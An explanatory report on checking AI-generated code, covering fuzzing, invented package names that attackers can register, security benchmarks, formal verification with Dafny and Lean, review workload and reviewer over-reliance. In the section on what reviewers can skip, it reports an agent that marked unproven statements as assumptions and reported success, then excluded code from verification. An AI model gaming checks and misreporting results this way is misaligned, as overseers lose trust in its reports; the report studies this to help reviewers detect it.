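Dynamic tests can find bugs only in the program states they reach. The compression library zlib already had fuzzing tests when the security firm Trail of Bits used an OpenAI model to test it further. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that the model's most successful test program found bugs in states that arise only when the operating system holds up the flow of data. The standard tests, which fed random inputs to the library's functions, didn't create those conditions. A crash during testing can also be a false alarm, since weaker models tend to report crashes that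 couldn't happen in practice.

### Dependencies that the model invented

Most programs rely on packages of code that other people publish in online registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Dependency checkers compare a program's packages with databases of known vulnerabilities, so they miss flaws that nobody has reported and may miss a malicious package that someone uploaded yesterday.

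AI systems add to this risk by naming packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name, upload malicious code under it, and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious upload could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some names.

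Attackers don't seem to have made much use of this so far. Only about 1% of the invented names appeared in the registries within six months. Churilov found that someone had registered one with malware after the experiment, and at least 23 other names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered a malicious package under that name, the installation succeeds. A check that only confirms each package exists will therefore approve the malicious ones. It is safer to accept packages from an approved list and have a person review any other new dependency.

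### How often AI-generated code is insecure

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, regularly tests models on 80 short programming tasks. Each asks for a function that the model could write in a secure or an insecure way, without mentioning security. Veracode then runs its own static scanner on the result. This table gives the share of tasks with secure code in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and, from July, in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026):

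| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Spring 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Run commands on the database | 82% | 83% |
| Weak cryptography | Break the encryption | 86% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another visitor's browser | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's log | 13% | 12% |

Veracode explains the gap by saying that models are good at local patterns, such as a safe database query, but bad at following data through a program. Part of the gap may also come from the tasks, because a model that writes one function doesn't always have enough context to determine whether another part of the program will make the text safe.

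The overall pass rate was 55% in spring and 56% in July. All the tasks leave room for an insecure solution, whereas plenty of ordinary code never handles untrusted input, so the tests don't support Veracode's conclusion that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities. Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result and uses its own product to judge whether code is secure. In the July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the company says that it tested raw models rather than agents, and recommends several of its products.

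In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested code written by agents, using real attacks instead of a scanner. They took 150 known vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. They set three tasks for each vulnerability, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of tasks.

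In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a Java service that imports YAML files. It wrote its own test program, expanded it from 27 checks to 33, and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all 4 security tests because it used a default setting that lets an uploaded file create objects of the attacker's choice. Two other agents used the safe setting.

Agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure, probably because careful programmers add the necessary checks anyway. The figure was 18.3% for access control, the kind of check missing from `find_orders`, and 0.7% for flaws that reveal private information. An agent given only a description of what a feature should do has little reason to consider what the feature should not allow.

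Adding a general one-sentence request for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two of the other three models retested gained about 16 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. Leaks of private information remained a problem, so developers should also state specific rules, such as "customers may see only their own orders".

These scores are probably much lower than agents would get on everyday work, because the benchmark includes only places where developers had already made a security mistake and favours vulnerabilities with large fixes. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests and was one of the six tested, though it ranked in the middle. The results also describe agents working alone. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that studies of people who program with an assistant have reached partly conflicting conclusions.

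### Proving that code meets a specification

Formal verification can rule out a fault on every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must guarantee. A verifier then checks a proof that the program meets the specification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to show that no input can break the specification. Programs with loops usually need hints, such as a statement that remains true each time the loop runs, and finding these hints used to take experts much of their time.

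The proof covers only what the specification says. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate this with a program that is supposed to sort a list. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that no number in the output be larger than any number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets this requirement because it has no numbers to compare. Dafny therefore accepts the program, and the proof is correct even though the program is useless.

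The specification forgot to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. One more line fixes it:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs. Dafny now rejects the empty list for any nonempty input. A specification that required only the same set of values would let a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], losing an item.

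AI-generated programs can pass formal verification without any specification of the correct result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier method for generating verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line. Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but it had no general statement of the right answer to check. A tool can automatically flag a missing `ensures` line, but a weak one is harder to detect. In the researchers' own system, which required a specification, 11% of the fully verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, though errors in translating the code or in the tests could also contribute.

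People write faulty specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports using AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems with specifications written by people. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

### How quickly AI proofs have improved

In 2025, writing the proof was still a serious obstacle. That year's vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 problems, each starting from a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives a pass rate of only 27% when the benchmark was released for the problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Models did better when they only had to supply missing hints for existing Dafny programs. On a benchmark of that task, the best single model in the vericoding study reached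 about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for a newer system.

*VeriContest* (May 2026) tested ten models on about a thousand competition problems in Rust. The best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%, but a valid proof for only 13.8%. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems for the full set of 1,007 problems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

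The model in the October result was newer, but it also had more help. Each of the original models had one attempt, whereas Opus 5.5 could submit a proof up to 40 times and read the errors after each try. The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the original type of proof task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, allowing up to ten attempts. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in all. The researchers' company builds the verifier, but a separate program checks every proof, so their commercial interest matters less than Veracode's.

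The October project started from specifications that experts had already reviewed. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their method will work on customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. Larger proofs are also getting faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a researcher used Claude to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof by hand had taken several months.

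### What a reviewer can skip and what still needs reading

A reviewer doesn't have to read a machine-checked proof or search the verified code for violations of the specification. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) goes further and says that its proofs eliminate any need to examine verified code. This is reasonable for a compiler whose specification requires the output to behave like the input, but most specifications cover much less.

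In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify a collection of security software, including a program for SSH, a standard for secure remote login. The agent's SSH code swapped two values when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded and the login appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs for the SSH code ruled out crashes and similar errors, but nobody had specified how to calculate the keys. A reviewer therefore has to compare the specification with the original requirement, and tests against independent software remain useful.

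The reviewer also needs a list of everything the verifier accepted without proof. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements, it marked them as assumptions and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from verification instead. Software can find most of these evasions. Serbanuta and colleagues, for instance, reject a proof if the agent has changed the theorem or used any assumption beyond Lean's three standard ones.

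Code outside the proof needs the same tests and scans as any other code. Agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another agent attacked the program with 105 million fuzzing runs and found no memory errors in its own code. The agent did crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified, and found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

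The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug that has since been fixed. For most teams, such bugs are probably a much smaller risk than a bad specification.

Proofs about a program's output also don't cover how long it takes to run, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing. Philipp tested for this separately. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues for proving that running time doesn't depend on the key, which requires a specification that covers timing.

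As proofs become easier to produce, reviewers spend more of their time on specifications, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents write those too. Amster and colleagues use one model to translate a specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model to compare the translation with the request. For the sorting example, the translation would say only that the output is in order. On Dafny specifications, their method scored 93.1%, the average of the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of bad ones it caught. A single model that saw the request and the specification together scored 84.0%. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the method had almost no advantage with the strongest model once the single model was given the same guidance.

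Reading a specification can still take a while. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, says that a full protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct had Claude build a page that showed each Lean statement beside its English version, which made the checking much easier.

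## Time and capacity for human review

Tests, scans and proofs leave some questions for a person to answer, such as whether a change does what the team wanted. Answering them takes time, and many teams now produce code faster than they can read it.

### What a reviewer has to do

The reviewer of the earlier pull request, which retries failed calls to a payment provider, first has to understand what the change is for. It might be meant to keep the shop running during an outage or to make sure no order is ever lost, and these goals may need different code. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) presents a model of review, drawing on interviews and observations, in which reviewers go back and forth between questions and code until they can decide.

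The reviewer then traces the behaviour through code that the pull request doesn't change. Whether a retry charges the customer twice depends on the existing function that creates the payment request. The provider can recognise and ignore a retry that carries the original request number, but the customer may pay twice if the retry gets a new one. The reviewer also has to judge the tests by asking which faults would make them fail. Finally, the reviewer has to run the change, in this case with the provider's confirmation blocked.

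At 400 lines an hour, a 40-line change takes six minutes to read, but the rest of the review could easily take an hour. Reading speed is a poor way to estimate how long a small, risky change takes to review.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers refer to unchanged code. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the name-matching software missed many of them. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Comments on human-written changes followed a similar pattern, so the extra work for reviewers seems to come from the size of the codebase rather than from AI.

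The person submitting AI-generated code can do some of this work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of practitioners, that the effort of reviewing AI-written code depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence beyond passing CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain it. The reviewer has to make up for whatever is missing. The paper also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

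### Reading speed and change size

The best-known advice on reading speed comes from a 2006 study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells the review tool that Cisco's developers used. SmartBear summarized the study itself in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

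These are sensible rules of thumb, but the evidence for the exact numbers is weak. The summary omits the statistical methods. Nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so a low count of defects found could mean that the reviewer missed some or that the code had few. Reviewers may also read faster when the code is simple. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a literature review, gives a stricter limit of 200 lines an hour and warns that time pressure leads reviewers to approve changes hastily or leave them unreviewed.

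More recent data also suggest that reviewers run out of attention. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would get any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from 5 files to 20 cuts the odds by roughly three quarters. A file may get no comments because nothing is wrong with it, so an experiment they describe is better evidence. Its 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last.

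Making changes as small as possible may not help, though. In the same data, files were least likely to need a bug fix at their next change when the pull request had about ten files. They were more likely to need one when it had two or three files, or more than 20. One explanation is that a very small change doesn't give the reviewer enough context. Another is that small changes are often patches to code already causing trouble, and the analysis didn't control for how complex each file was.

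### How much more code there is to read

The review load can grow quickly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports, using figures from May 2026, that lines of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

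An increase of 105.9% multiplies the lines per change by 2.06, and an increase of 51% multiplies the number of changes by 1.51. Together they give

2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

times as many lines per developer. This is an approximation, because it assumes that both averages describe the same set of changes. Meta measured size only for changes that people merged, and its count of changes per developer may include others.

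Open-source AI projects have had a similar increase. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied repositories from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Multiplying output by comment rate suggests that reviewers write about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but across nearly three times as much code. This is roughly what one would expect if the time available for review had not changed.

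Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had run the agent. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

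Developers often describe review as the bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of the 377 respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies think they have this problem, but the answers fit the measurements from Meta and open-source projects.

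The survey's answers about standards are more worrying. Only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understand what a change is for but not every detail.

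### Review hours for a team of eight

Suppose eight developers each open four pull requests a week, averaging 100 changed lines, and one colleague reads each pull request. The table shows what happens if the team's output then grows as much as Meta's did.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a week | 32 | 48 |
| Lines per pull request | 100 | 206 |
| Lines to review a week | 3,200 | 9,950 |
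| Review hours at 400 lines an hour | 8 | 25 |
| Review hours at 200 lines an hour | 16 | 50 |

*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. In a 40-hour week, that is 2.8 hours each, or about 22 hours for the team. Before the growth, 22 hours was enough at either review speed. After it, 22 hours is slightly too little at 400 lines an hour and covers less than half the work at 200. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of the research programmers surveyed spent up to five hours a week on review. Even if all eight developers spent five hours each, they would have only 40 of the 50 hours needed at 200 lines an hour.

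The starting figures are invented, so a team should use its own. The estimate is too low for changes that need a lot of tracing or a second reading after corrections, and too high when many of the lines are in files that nobody has to read closely.

At 400 lines an hour, this team falls about two and a half hours further behind each week, so after nine weeks it has a full week's reviewing to catch up on. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues with a mathematical model that delays can also grow even when the average task gets shorter. AI may speed up most tasks but make a few take much longer, because someone has to find and correct its mistakes.

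A standard formula from queueing theory shows how this works. If tasks reach one person at random times, the average wait before that person starts a task is

*λ* × E[*S*²] / (2 × (1 − *λ* × E[*S*]))

where *λ* is the number of tasks arriving per hour, *S* is the number of hours that a task takes, and E means the average. With one task an hour, each taking exactly half an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes. Now suppose that AI reduces nine tasks in ten to 10 minutes, but the tenth takes three hours. The average task now takes 27 minutes instead of 30, yet the average wait rises to 50 minutes. The formula squares the task times, so the rare three-hour tasks account for nearly all of the delay.

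### Paying for review with time saved on coding

If agents save developers enough time, the team can spend some of it on review. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of about half. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning them up.

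That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both margins of error included no change. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because some developers wouldn't take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without it.

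In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts even the lower figures, partly because developers in its first trial had badly overestimated the time saving.

Both experiments measured how long the developer took to do the task, but not how long a colleague took to review the result. A developer who finishes faster can still make the team's review problem worse. To judge whether a team has spare time for review, a manager should look at the hours spent and the length of the review queue, because people's impressions of how much faster they work are unreliable.

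### Keeping the queue within capacity

A team that relies on human review should limit the size of changes, and 400 lines is a reasonable starting point, with an exception for mechanical edits that strong tests cover. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed 2,500 hours to read the million lines of the Bun rewrite, so no size limit for human review would have suited that project. For ordinary work, the team can tell the agent to split a task before starting it. Splitting matters more with some agents than with others. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Claude Code's pull requests had a median size about eight times that of the other groups and waited longer for a first review.

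When a pull request is split, each part should still make sense by itself, with its tests and the code that uses it. However, *DeputyDev* (2025), an evaluation of an AI review tool, notes that small pull requests take more time per line because every pull request has some fixed overhead. Pull requests still need a size limit when an AI reviews them. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), pull requests reviewed by GitHub Copilot merged sooner, but this advantage shrank as the number of added lines grew.

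The team should also reserve review hours in its schedule, as it would for meetings, and split them into sessions of about an hour. It should leave some of that time free, because in the formula above, raising the share of reviewing time in use from 80% to 95% makes the average wait nearly five times as long. The developer who prompted the agent should read the change before asking a colleague to review it. At Cisco, reviewers found very few defects in changes that the author had annotated first. SmartBear checked 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had usually found the defects themselves while preparing their notes. If an agent writes the notes instead, a person may not have checked the code.

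If the review queue keeps growing despite the reserved hours, the team should slow the agents down. With 22.4 hours a week, the team of eight can read 8,960 lines at 400 lines an hour, so it would have to produce 10% less code than in the table. At 200 lines an hour, it would have to produce 55% less. A simple rule is to start no new agent tasks while more than a week's reviewing is waiting. Until the queue shrinks, developers can review, and agents can split up large changes or add missing tests.

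*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that requiring a person to read every line slows agents to human reading speed, and recommends matching the amount of review to the risk. This is a good argument against reading every line, but the limit still has to apply to whatever the team decides a person must read. Meta lets some low-risk changes through without a human reviewer, and also caps how many each automated task may produce in a day. A written standard should list the changes that always need human review. In Kerner's article, CodeRabbit's chief executive suggests that an engineer who owns the relevant area should review changes to payments, access rules, database structure and interfaces that several programs share.

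### Whether more time finds more defects

Giving reviewers more time doesn't ensure that they will find more defects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This doesn't show that review is useless, because comments are often about style, and complex files may attract both more comments and more bugs. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants reviewed four Python files written entirely by people, in which some passages were falsely labelled as written by a language model. Participants spent more time on the labelled code but didn't examine it more thoroughly.

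*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that compulsory human review of agents' code delays delivery and gives only the appearance of assurance, and that agents should do the reviewing instead. That criticism is hardest to answer when reviewers lack time. Someone who approves 2,000 lines in an hour can't have checked most of them, and the team should either give reviewers more time or stop counting the approval as a safeguard.

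Beyond that point, the rule for when to check also applies to each extra half-hour. The earlier billing change had a one-in-ten chance of a serious defect that would cost $10,000. If half an hour of review costs $75 and the first half-hour would find 40% of such defects, it prevents $400 of expected loss and is worth doing. If a second half-hour would raise the share to 45%, it prevents only another $50, less than the review costs, so the reviewer should stop or do something different, such as running the change with the payment confirmation blocked.

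These percentages are invented, but a team can estimate its own by planting known faults in practice pull requests and giving reviewers different amounts of time. The team can also check whether reviewers understood what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors at AI companies question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to delay any release that depends on the work. The full procedure would be excessive for a team of eight, but a colleague could pick one merged change a week and ask its reviewer what happens when the riskiest step fails.

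## Evidence that reviewers rely on AI code too much or too little

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve incorrect code, or reject correct code, because an AI system produced it. Ordinary reviews don't reveal how often this happens, because nobody knows for certain at the time which changes are correct. Researchers therefore ask people to judge a prepared mix of correct and incorrect output, and count how often they accept the incorrect output and reject the correct output.

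### Counting both errors

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 AI-generated changes, of which 80 are correct and 20 contain a planted fault:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong changes | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The reviewer accepted 8 of the 20 wrong changes, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected 8 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%.

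The reviewer's overall acceptance rate is 80%, the same as the share of correct changes, but this doesn't show how well the reviewer tells correct changes from wrong ones. A colleague who accepted 80% of the changes at random would, on average, approve 16 of the 20 wrong ones, twice as many as the reviewer did. Real acceptance rates are just as ambiguous. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, which could mean that they were too suspicious or that most of the outputs were bad.

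The share of correct decisions can mislead too. The reviewer in the table got 84 of 100 decisions right, but someone who approved everything unread would have got 80. If the agent improved until only 2 changes in 100 were wrong, that person would get 98 right.

It is more useful to compare how often the reviewer accepts correct changes with how often they accept wrong ones. In the table these rates are 90% and 40%, a gap of 50 percentage points. The colleague accepts 80% of both, so their gap is zero.

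The gap is also useful for judging attempts to reduce over-reliance, because anyone can accept fewer wrong changes by rejecting more of everything. Suppose a warning makes the reviewer in the table reject a random quarter of the changes they would otherwise have accepted. They now accept 6 wrong changes instead of 8, and 54 correct ones instead of 72. Over-reliance falls to 30%, but under-reliance rises to 32.5% and the gap shrinks to 37.5 points. The warning prevents 2 wrong acceptances but causes 18 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong change does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

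A person who accepts an AI's answer might have reached the same answer alone, so acceptance doesn't always show reliance. Some experiments therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and record whether they change their answer. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI offers the right one is under-reliance.

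### Writing code with an early assistant

The best-known experiment on overconfidence, and one of the oldest, is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). It gave 47 people five short programming tasks with security risks. A randomly chosen 33 had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and the other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals.

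In four of the tasks, fewer people with the assistant wrote a secure solution:

| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, showed no clear difference in security. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. The assistant users who trusted it most also tended to write the least secure answers. On the file task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure ones.

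In the signing task, for example, the assistant gave one participant code that failed to run because it didn't load a library it needed. The participant fixed that, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code, which was still insecure. The tests had checked only that the function produced a signature.

The percentages make these results look stronger than they are. The 21% who signed messages securely were three people in a group of 14. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also didn't control which suggestions were correct, so their results can't show how often people relied on the assistant too much. Some people may have written insecure code because having an assistant led them to search the web less.

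The experiment dates from 2022, and later studies of people who program with an assistant have partly contradicted one another. An earlier experiment, which Perry and colleagues discuss, used a weaker Codex model and only C, and it was inconclusive, like their own C task. The models have also changed a great deal. In Veracode's July 2026 tests, current models wrote a safe database query 83% of the time, so the percentages above are a poor guide to today's tools. The mismatch between confidence and security is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on people as well as on the model.

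### Complex code and AI labels

A much larger recent experiment did account for whether the suggestions were right. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and, as part of the review, to accept or reject a revision, a small edit proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. On GitHub, accepting one takes a single click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labelled as written by a human or an AI.

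Developers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label saying who made the revision had no statistically supported effect, and there was no clear sign that complexity mattered more under one label than the other. This suggests that people accept wrong revisions largely because they can't tell whether the code is right, whoever wrote it. If so, making changes easier to understand will help more than warning that AI makes mistakes.

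The finding also affects the calculation of whether a check is worth its cost. In the earlier billing example, review left $500 of expected loss. Suppose complex code is twice as likely to have the $10,000 defect (20% instead of 10%) and reviewers catch it only 30% of the time instead of 50%. The expected loss after review is then 0.2 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $1,400. The review is still worth doing because it prevents $600 of expected loss, but the change also needs other safeguards.

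The result for labels is less conclusive. If half of the 385 developers judged a wrong revision, about 96 saw each label. With groups of that size, a difference of less than 20 percentage points in acceptance rates could easily go undetected. Labels may also matter more in other tasks. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew a language model had written the code were better at checking and repairing it.

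### Starting from an AI's review

People can rely on an AI's opinion of code as well as on AI-written code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. They analysed 72 reviews of these programs by 29 developers, all but one of them professionals.

In a third of the reviews, the developer started without an existing review. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its points. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every issue planted in the code. The researchers had written this review themselves but told the developers it was automated, to see how people would treat a near-perfect tool.

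| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. This made their reviews longer without helping them find more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated how serious the issues were on a scale from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. For example, GPT-4 suggested comments for code that was already fairly clear but missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

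The AI reviews saved no time. Developers took longer on average when they used them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even with the complete review, developers had to read each point and check it against the code.

The 89% is an acceptance rate, so it doesn't show over-reliance by itself. The defects that people failed to add are better evidence. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about 50%. If the two had found issues independently of each other, together they would have found

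1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

or 71%. The developers who started from GPT-4's review still found only 50%. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because some issues are easy for both a person and an AI to spot. But the developers also seem to have looked less widely. The reviews that began with GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for the reviews without AI. Some developers may have treated a lack of comments on a line as a sign that the line was fine. Counting accepted suggestions can't detect this kind of over-reliance, because there was no suggestion to accept.

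Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment, with only 24 reviews of each kind, may have been too small to detect some effects. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a better AI reviewer would point out more of the serious issues. When people were given the complete reviews, nearly all the planted issues ended up in the final review, which shows how much a better AI reviewer could help. This result doesn't show how carefully people checked, because someone who kept every point without reading it would have done just as well.

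### What developers report and what they do

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, about how they use AI coding tools. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

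The last figure is weak evidence of over-reliance, because it covers everything a person has ever accepted from an AI tool. Suppose a developer accepts 500 pieces of code, each with a 1% chance of a hidden bug. The chance that at least one has a bug is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%. Even an excellent reviewer would probably answer yes, and most programmers could say the same about code from their colleagues.

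A developer who skims a throwaway script may be making good use of their time, so reading every line isn't always the right standard. But respondents who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often. The correlation was −0.53, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Respondents gave both answers from memory, so general conscientiousness could explain part of this. Reading every line was also more common among experienced respondents, with 21 of the 41 who had eight or more years of programming experience doing so, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven years.

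Latif and colleagues also watched 14 other developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. Three of them read every generated file before running anything. Two didn't read the code and checked almost everything by looking at the application on the screen. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change a part of what they had built. Three couldn't find the relevant code, including the two who hadn't read it. Two others had typed almost none of their code but found the right place quickly, because their teams' instruction files had made the agent follow a familiar structure.

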